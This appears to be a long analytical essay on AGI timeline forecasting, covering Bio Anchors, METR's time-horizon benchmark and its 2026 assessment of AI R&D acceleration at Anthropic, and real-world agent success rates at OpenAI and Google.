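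| Threshold (effective FLOP) | Probability before | Chance of no AGI at 10²⁸ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10³⁰ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 10³³ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 10³⁶ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |

The run rules out the lowest threshold but provides no evidence about which of the other three is more likely. A forecaster who thought 10³⁰ was three times as likely as 10³⁶ before the run would still think so afterwards.

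The expected distance to AGI also shrinks by less than the progress made. The average exponent was 31.5 before the run and is 33 after it. If the largest run was 10²⁶ when the forecaster made the first estimate, AGI was then 5.5 orders of magnitude away on average. The largest run has since grown by two orders of magnitude, but the expected distance has fallen by only half an order of magnitude, to 5.

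In practice, a failed attempt does not fully rule out a threshold, because a developer can have enough compute and still fail through poor design or bad data. If the chance of such a failure is 30%, the probability that the threshold is 10²⁷ falls to 9% instead of zero.

Forecasters can learn more by predicting something that happens before AGI. Tom Davidson's model allows this because it includes a compute gap between partial and full automation. Suppose that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs a ten-thousandth of the compute that AGI needs. If AGI needs 10³³ FLOP, 20% automation should come at 10²⁹, and if AGI needs 10³⁶, it should come at 10³². Observers could therefore tell the two thresholds apart long before AGI.

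But this works only for someone who knows the size of the gap. If 20% automation arrived at 10²⁹, a forecaster who thought the gap was tenfold would infer a threshold of 10³⁰, and one who thought it was ten-millionfold would infer 10³⁶. Both thresholds would be based partly on evidence, but the forecasters would disagree as much as before.

### Which of Cotra's anchors AI has passed

Training runs have tested only the bottom of Cotra's range. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so comparing Grok 4 with them requires an estimate of how much algorithms improved over the next five years. If they improved threefold per year, the total gain was about 240-fold, and Grok 4's training was equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, the gain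 was only about fourfold, and the equivalent is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The median of her lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, lies between those two figures, so whether AI has passed even her lowest anchor depends on how fast algorithms improved. The next lowest, the short-horizon anchor at 10³², is far above both figures. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's, with another year of threefold algorithmic progress, would still be equivalent to less than 4 × 10³⁰.

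Each anchor is a range, so a training run can rule out part of that range. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors used earlier, 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP covers two thirds of the lifetime anchor's range, 12% of the short-horizon range, 6% of the genome range and almost none of the other ranges. Assuming that Grok 4 was not transformative, ruling out these parts removes about 7% of the total probability. The median compute requirement rises by a factor of about 2.3, and the median date becomes less than two years later.

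That change is small given that, on the same estimate, Grok 4 had about a million times the effective compute of AlphaStar, the system Cotra used to set her lower limit. Correcting her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which people could measure, moved the date several times as far.

### Kokotajlo's shorter requirement

Forecasters revise their thresholds before AI reaches them. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Daniel Kokotajlo to lower the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years of work to one. METR had estimated that model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, so nobody had observed what an AI with a horizon of either length could do.

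He could still have learned something, because his estimate of the required horizon depends on how much useful work he thinks an AI with a given horizon can do. If a model with a 12-hour horizon helps programmers more than he expected, he has some reason to think that horizons understate usefulness and that a shorter one will be enough. Suppose he had thought requirements of one year and three years equally likely, and had thought a model this useful was twice as likely if the true requirement was one year. He should then favour one year by two to one.

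The factor of two is a judgement. An outsider can check it only if the forecaster writes down beforehand what a 12-hour model should be able to do under each threshold. Otherwise the forecaster can justify almost any change in the threshold by citing an impression of the latest model, which makes the threshold a free parameter that can be set to give whatever date seems right.

Kokotajlo may also have counted the same evidence twice, because newer models' results had also helped persuade him to shorten his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If Opus 4.6 impressed him because it could complete long tasks, that ability moved his date through both the growth rate and the threshold.

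Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling. The shorter doubling time brought it forward by more than 14 months, assuming steady growth and an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours for Opus 4.6, which would put one work-year nearly ten doublings away. The cut is also small compared with the range Kokotajlo had considered possible in December, a month to a hundred years, which spans ten doublings. The cut looks like a reasonable response to weak evidence, but nobody else can verify that it was the right size.

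### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research is the main alternative to guessing at a threshold. This speed-up drives the later stages of most of these forecasting models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed attempt so far to measure it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they could examine benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount,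 code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main public measurement is the 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores since October 2025. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

Three of the models behind that estimate are unreleased, and The Indian Express reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The evidence that progress has stayed fast depends heavily on models that outsiders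 cannot test.

The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. A slow baseline inflates the ratio. If growth before October 2025 was about a quarter below its normal rate, a true acceleration of 1.4 times would look like 1.9 times. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate how much the models have improved at other work.

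METR's overall judgement, which also draws on other evidence, is a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. It covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within the team.

Readers cannot check most of the basis for that judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions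 but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR, an outside group, has seen the data, which is uncommon for forecasts. But the public has to rely on METR's word for the conclusion, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

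Faster progress is weak evidence about future feedback unless AI caused it. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, that guess implies progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

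Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. According to that reasoning, more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but they do not explain why it has lasted. Most of the argument behind the 80% figure is redacted.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano read the result differently and attribute much of the faster progress to spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. Suppose the pace of software improvement is proportional to the square root of research labour times experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much of both as past growth would have given it, software would improve twice as fast with no help from AI. With software responsible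 for half to two thirds of past progress, overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, well within METR's range.

A large acceleration has happened before with a different main cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new kind of model can evidently speed up progress by as much as METR measured. METR had headcount and compute records that could help determine the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, but readers of the public report don't have them.

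Staff surveys do not resolve the dispute either. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

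Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the answers might be about right. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. She notes that capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. She estimates that it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The lower figure follows if software contributed two thirds of past progress, and the higher if it contributed half.

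Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of two to three times for software and gets four to nine times for labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. She means that researchers would do ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

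The match with the 12-fold figure from the polls is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumed role of labour. If labour and compute are equally important (a labour exponent of 0.5), a 2.5-fold software speed-up requires labour to be about six times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7, labour must be less than four times as fast, and with an exponent of 0.3, 21 times. These figures don't account for problems getting harder.

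Other researchers had found much smaller labour gains hard to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold speed-up to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without it. The author thought this very unlikely for the models of the time, and wrote that their timelines would be radically shorter if they believed it.

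### Whether a speed-up replaces the threshold

If AI's help with research compounds quickly enough, a forecaster hardly needs to know where the threshold for human-level AI lies. Cotra describes a naive extrapolation in which it compounds that quickly and superintelligence arrives within a year. The table illustrates this with a simpler version. A baseline year is the progress Anthropic made in a typical year before October 2025. The table assumes that the company now makes two baseline years of progress per year and that this speed changes smoothly. It shows how long Anthropic would take to cover two arbitrary distances, depending on how much each further two baseline years of progress change the speed.

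| Effect of each further two baseline years | Time to cover 10 baseline years | Time to cover 20 baseline years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles | 16.8 months | 17.3 months |
| Speed rises by a quarter | 36 months | 48 months |
| Speed stays the same | 60 months | 120 months |

Doubling the distance adds about two weeks in the first row and five years in the last. A measured speed-up removes the need for a threshold only if it keeps compounding strongly, and METR's single change of slope does not show which row is closest to the truth. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months but was not confident about that, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

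The rate of compounding can be tested soon, unlike a threshold for AGI. Over the next year, Anthropic should make about 3.4 baseline years of progress if the first row is right, 2.3 if the second is, and 2 if the third is. Given how uncertain the current estimate is, METR might be able to tell the first row from the third by then, but it would need longer to tell the second from the third.

Even strong compounding can stop at work that AI cannot speed up. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. McCandlish wrote in his summary of the report that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If researchers spend a tenth of their time deciding what to work on, and AI does not help with that, they can work at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else. Cotra thinks they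 already have about that much speed-up.

Past that point, the forecaster needs to know when AI's research judgement will be good enough to replace theirs. The threshold is then a level of judgement instead of an amount of compute or a task length. This is somewhat better because researchers can test judgement directly, but they still have to decide what level is enough.

Anthropic's automation index has a similar difficulty, though its scale has a natural end. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that 26% of the measured work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. No measured area had reached AL5.

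A forecaster could extrapolate the share of work that AI leads to 100% without inventing a threshold. But if AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the rest, which the 26% doesn't count. The share that AI leads could also rise quickly through routine work and then stall on the choice of research directions, in which case the date would depend on the last few per cent, as in Davidson's model.

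METR has also tried a measure, the expenditure horizon, that does not rely on a company's internal data. It is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same research improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300.

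The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. These gains are far smaller than the tenfold speed-up Cotra infers, but the figures are only loosely comparable. The AI models worked alone on a program that people had already improved 78 times, whereas Anthropic's staff use newer models as assistants on many kinds of problem. Other evaluators can repeat the contest, which is its main advantage over staff surveys. They would still have to choose the budget at which AI research counts as automated, and AGI would also have to do nearly all other cognitive work.

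### When nobody agrees that the threshold has been crossed

People can still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, even when it is written down and based on a measurable quantity. Anthropic's safety policy sets such a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause.

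In August, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already reached a factor of 2. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently reach that level, while Cotra read the evidence as showing that it already had.

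These people disagree by a few per cent about one quantity, despite having much of the same data. For AGI, there is no agreed quantity to estimate. Researchers have repeatedly built tests that seemed to require general ability, then found that AI could pass them and still not do much of the work people had in mind. By 2018, as Second Thoughts points out, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks.

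The same problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The best score in March had been about 0.5%. OpenAI declared the test saturated, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

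People who change their definition after such a result may have good reasons, since the test may have measured less than they thought. But the elimination example assumed that everyone could tell whether a model was AGI. Suppose training Astra had taken 10²⁸ effective FLOP. Someone who accepted it as AGI would keep the threshold of 10²⁷ and drop the other three, while someone who did not would drop 10²⁷ and keep the rest.

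## Whether benchmark trends measure the abilities AGI would need

People who stop treating a test as a sign of AGI once AI passes it are questioning its construct validity, or how well it measures the ability it is meant to represent. The same question applies to trends. If METR's tasks differ from the work AGI would have to do, a forecast based on them would extrapolate the wrong quantity, even if METR measured the time horizon perfectly.

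The error in a forecast based on METR's tasks depends on how AI's performance on those tasks compares with its performance on real work over time. If the time horizon on real work is always shorter by the same factor, the forecast has only a level error. If the horizon also grows more slowly, the forecast has a slope error too, which affects distant dates more. For some work, how long a task takes humans may not predict whether AI can do it, in which case there would be no horizon to extrapolate.

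Fithian and Drew Nguyen's re-analysis lists five conditions for a time horizon to be valid. The tasks must represent real work, a single number must describe each AI's ability well, and human time must mean the same thing for every task. Human time must also predict which tasks are hard for AI, and multiplying it by a given factor must always add the same amount of difficulty. The two statisticians tested only the last two and assumed the first three, which are the ones most critics dispute.

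Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but it does worse elsewhere. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job did not correlate with a model's success on it. One of the 2025 METR paper's main authors writes, in a list of limitations METR published about nine months later, that price should be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours and that the result is still unexplained.

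Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects the idea of a true slope. He argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, we can tell that AI is improving but not how fast. This is probably right about capability in general, but a forecaster doesn't need an interval scale. If a milestone arrives at a particular horizon, it doesn't matter whether each doubling on the way was an equal improvement. The forecaster does need a stable relation between the horizon and the work.

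### Tasks that a program can score

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark offers almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own description of its tasks. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended solutions or value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that a task at work usually connects to other tasks, that its goals may change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

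METR accepts most of this. Its list of limitations notes that people do most months-long projects with others, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can carry out a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. According to the list, there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involved back-and-forth with a person. A forecaster who sets the threshold at one work-year must choose between the same two readings, and the resulting forecast dates could easily be years apart.

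METR's best reply is that AI improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the benchmark's longer tasks. This is evidence that the benchmark misstates how capable AI is, but not how fast it improves. However, a program scored the messy tasks too, so the comparison cannot show how fast AI improves at work that no program can score.

Progress on such work may be slower because AI companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that can be graded automatically. Any task that METR can grade automatically could also serve as training material. METR acknowledges that a gradable benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' training tasks to avoid overstating real-world performance, and that this is hard to achieve. The post *METR Time Horizons* also warns that the fast recent trend could be an artefact of measuring coding, which the companies concentrate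 on.

If this training gives AI a fixed advantage on gradable tasks, the trend overstates the horizon on other work but not its growth rate. But each new model may get more of this training than the last, and then the trend would overstate the growth rate too. Suppose that for every doubling of the horizon on gradable tasks, the horizon on other work grows by only four fifths of a doubling. The doubling time for other work is then 4.5 months instead of 3.6, and the forecast date for a horizon of 100 work-years is 11 months later.

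METR's choice of tasks could bias the slope in the same direction. Like most benchmark developers, its staff mostly build tasks that current models fail but future ones might manage within a year or two. They try to make these tasks equally fair to people and AI, but METR concedes that selection bias is possible. Work that nobody expects AI to manage soon is less likely to be included, so the trend could continue on a new suite even if AI had stopped improving at that work.

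### Human times and the scarcity of long tasks

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. About four people typically attempted each task. METR describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. METR replies that being consistent mattered more than which convention it chose.

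That answer works for the slope. If all the testers took twice as long as the people whose jobs are at stake, forecasts would be only 3.6 months too early. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis supports this. The largest shift it found in the level of the horizons, a factor of 2.3, would move every date by about four months. A 10% change in the doubling time, larger than any the re-analysis produced, would move the date for 100 work-years by about the same amount. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%. But ErnestScribbler used METR's existing tasks, so the re-analysis doesn't test whether those tasks resemble real work.

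Errors that grow with task length are more serious. METR's author argues that even these would hardly affect the doubling time, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, with the error growing evenly with each doubling, an AI measured as advancing by 13 doublings would have advanced by only 12. The published doubling time would then be about 8% too short.

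The reassurance fails if the error is mostly in the longer tasks. The same list credits this point to Tom Cunningham, also at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a mistake in guessing their lengths would distort recent growth most. If the whole factor of two falls within the last four measured doublings, there were really only three. A published doubling time of 3.6 months should then be 4.8, and the slower rate alone would delay the forecast date for reaching 100 work-years by 15 months. The error could also be in the opposite direction and hide some of the acceleration.

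The small number of long tasks makes any such error harder to detect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the number of samples as 14 and points readers to a critique by Shashwat Goel. The suite had 170 tasks at the time, so the 14 can cover only part of the range of task lengths, but a frontier model's horizon depends mostly on a small part of that range. Cotra noted the same weakness in discussing Claude Opus 4.6, and advised against taking its 12-hour figure literally.

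Adding long tasks, as METR has done twice, narrows the confidence intervals but cannot correct errors in the task lengths. Someone still has to either pay several skilled people to spend a week or a month on each new task or guess how long they would take.

### Success half the time

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that AI's main problem has been reliability. He also thinks that much of the recent gain came from attaching tools such as code interpreters and verification software to the models. If so, part of the growth came from additions that developers can make only once, and the growth rate may not last.

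METR agrees that people shouldn't hand an AI every task shorter than the AI's time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98%, because failure has serious consequences or the work is hard to check. METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and the whole suite had fewer than that after its January revision. Almost all of the tasks would also have to work properly, because if 2% were broken, no AI could reach 99% at any length.

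If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stayed fixed, the 50% trend would overstate how much AI can do reliably, but not how fast that ability is growing. Witkin, despite his criticisms, accepts that AI has improved at a similar rate on both. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a nearly 11-fold difference, compared with four- to sixfold for the models in METR's 2025 data. The Decoder notes that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models.

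This could mean that AI was getting better at hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easier ones. It could also be a side effect of fitting one curve to tasks of all lengths, which can lower an AI's 80% horizon when it improves only on long tasks. One model measured on few long tasks is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, but figures from OpenAI show a similar pattern.

### Judgement and work outside software

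Almost all of this evidence concerns software, while AGI would have to do nearly all cognitive work. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's screen use is 19 to 24 months behind its programming. If screen use were the slowest field, it would delay AGI by at most that long, but nobody has measured most fields.

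In November 2026, METR also tested judgement, which matters for automating AI research because researchers have to decide what is worth doing. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of forecasts of rapid change, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

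These are only two tasks, and METR's own staff scored one of them. Still, they come much closer than coding tasks to measuring research taste. For the AI Futures Model, the rate at which research taste improves had to be inferred from other skills.

A result of zero useful designs shows that AI falls short, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how far short or how quickly AI is improving, because an AI that nearly produced a useful design scores the same as one that wasn't close. METR could track the growth of time horizons on coding tasks from seconds to hours partly because it had tasks short enough for GPT-2 to pass some of them. A similar series for judgement would need decisions easy enough for today's models to get right sometimes, and experts would need to rank the answers instead of passing or failing them.

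### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

Records of how AI performs in actual jobs avoid the problem of artificial tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such records from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published success rates by task length in September and updated them in November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

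Naam compares these with horizons estimated from benchmark scores, which are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Those ratios imply benchmark estimates of about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. The nine-hour estimate looks reasonable because METR's figure of one working week implies an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. Naam also says the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

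OpenAI's reported success rates for two ranges of task length provide a rough check. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table is based on fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as its task length.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
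|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 94 minutes | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The last row agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, because it leaves out all of his adjustments and extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those used to fit it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the reported scores. If OpenAI had reported 33% for the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and with 37% it would be 10 minutes.

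People can look at the same company and disagree about whether AI is on trend because the growth rate depends on the success rate used. At a 35% success rate, the horizon doubled almost as fast as METR's. At 80%, it barely grew, which supports Naam's claim about that success rate. The curve flattened because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks. Agents could do more of the hard work some of the time, but their reliability on easier work didn't improve as much.

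Task length is only part of what makes work hard for AI agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved coding the software that serves models to users. On the October curve, success falls from 79% to 25% when tasks become about 40 times longer. The kinds of task probably differ in length too, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of task type. Even so, the variation within one company may be as large as the gap Naam found between company work and the benchmark. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a smaller spread across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

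### How comparable the measures are

Naam estimates his benchmark figures using the rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The rule comes from models that METR had tested, and he applies it to newer ones. The extrapolation is fairly short, though, since METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, little more than one doubling below the nine hours implied for OpenAI. The gap with OpenAI's work would still be 15-fold if he used the measured four hours instead.

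The human hours are a bigger problem, because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI may time people who already know the work. Naam expects this to make up to a tenfold difference and concludes that his gaps are too large for it to explain. But if the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found on its own code applies at OpenAI, familiarity would account for most of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of between two and seven.

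Impossible tasks can distort an 80% horizon badly. If a tenth of the tasks cannot be done as given, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on the October curve it does so only on tasks a little over a third as long. If a fifth are impossible, no agent can reach 80%. A fixed share of impossible tasks would also make the 80% horizon grow slowly while the 50% horizon kept rising, as in the table. Naam's adjustment addresses this, and he says the remaining uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions, but the result depends on knowing the share of impossible tasks quite accurately.

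Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they gave agents harder tasks in October than in March, the success rates understate the improvement. Lenient scoring would have the opposite effect. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. If OpenAI counted some of that work as successful, the success rates overstate its agents' abilities.

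Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team with agents gets as much done as a team two thirds larger without them. People answer such questions loosely, but the answer would make little sense if agents were only good for 16-minute jobs. A researcher can save time by giving an agent a four-hour task and checking the result, even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The time saved depends on how long checking takes, which neither METR's horizon nor Naam's includes.

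### A constant gap or a widening one

If, despite these doubts, the 33-fold gap is real and constant, it amounts to a lag of about five doublings (log₂ 33). At 3.6 months per doubling, every milestone would arrive about 18 months later than the benchmark suggests. Google's 41-fold gap would mean a delay of 19 months, and a 100-fold gap would mean two years. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly, so most of his argument against the forecasts depends on the gap widening.

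The 18 months also apply only to a forecaster who stated the threshold in hours of real work. A forecaster who requires a METR horizon of one year for an automated coder may have chosen such a long one because real work is harder than METR's tasks. Naam notes that the AI 2027 forecasters used METR's definition of task length and knew that real-world times could be very different, so adding 18 months to their dates would count the same difficulty twice.

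If the gap is widening, a fixed correction is not enough. The table starts from a real-work horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success and assumes the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The last row uses the 19 months from the rough fit to OpenAI's figures.

| Doubling time on real work | Gap after one year | Time to one work-month | Time to one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 33 months | 46 months |
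| 5 months | 63-fold | 46 months | 64 months |
| 7 months | about 100-fold | 65 months | 90 months |
| 19 months | about 215-fold | 15 years | 20 years |

On the benchmark's own figures, a time horizon of nine hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach one work-year in 28 months. The constant gap adds a year and a half to that, and doubling every seven months on real work adds more than five years. The last row would put AGI beyond most current forecasts. It deserves little weight because a change of two percentage points moves it so much, but it shows why the growth rate at high success rates matters more than the size of the gap.

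In OpenAI's figures, the gap appears to widen at 80% and stay nearly constant at 35%. At 50%, the horizon on OpenAI's work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.8-fold growth. That difference is too small to interpret, since OpenAI's tasks may have changed over the period and METR changed its tasks in November. Google has published figures for only one period, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them.

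Waiting another year would help. The gap would then be about 33-fold if it is constant and 100-fold if real-work horizons double every seven months. Distinguishing between these two cases requires measurements accurate to within a factor of three. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 13, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates of individual horizons.

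A company could get an answer sooner by saving a fixed set of real tasks and running both old and new models on it. For example, OpenAI could give its October tasks to the models it had in March, which would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the work people give them. METR could run the same models on its own suite, so that both growth rates described the same systems. The company would also have to remove impossible tasks, have both newcomers and experienced staff estimate how long each task takes, and include enough short tasks to measure the 80% horizon directly. If the horizon on the saved tasks grew as fast as METR's at both 50% and 80% success, a forecaster could keep the benchmark's growth rate for this kind of work and correct only the horizon's level.

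## How past forecasts have fared and what their record can show

Most of the AGI arrival dates in recent forecasts are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. But Bio Anchors is now six years old and AI 2027 has been public for more than a year and a half, long enough to compare many of their inputs with what happened. Each comparison tests only one input, so a forecaster who was right about spending on chips can still be wrong about how much more AI must improve to reach AGI.

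### Bio Anchors and Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model. He used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which the earlier forecasters did not have, and projections of AI companies' plans for the next few years. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten that most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Bio Anchors. The table compares Cotra's yearly growth rates with those Crox took from Epoch AI.

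| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4× | Close to the forecast |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Included in the next row |
| Training compute (product of the rows above) | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | 10.7× |

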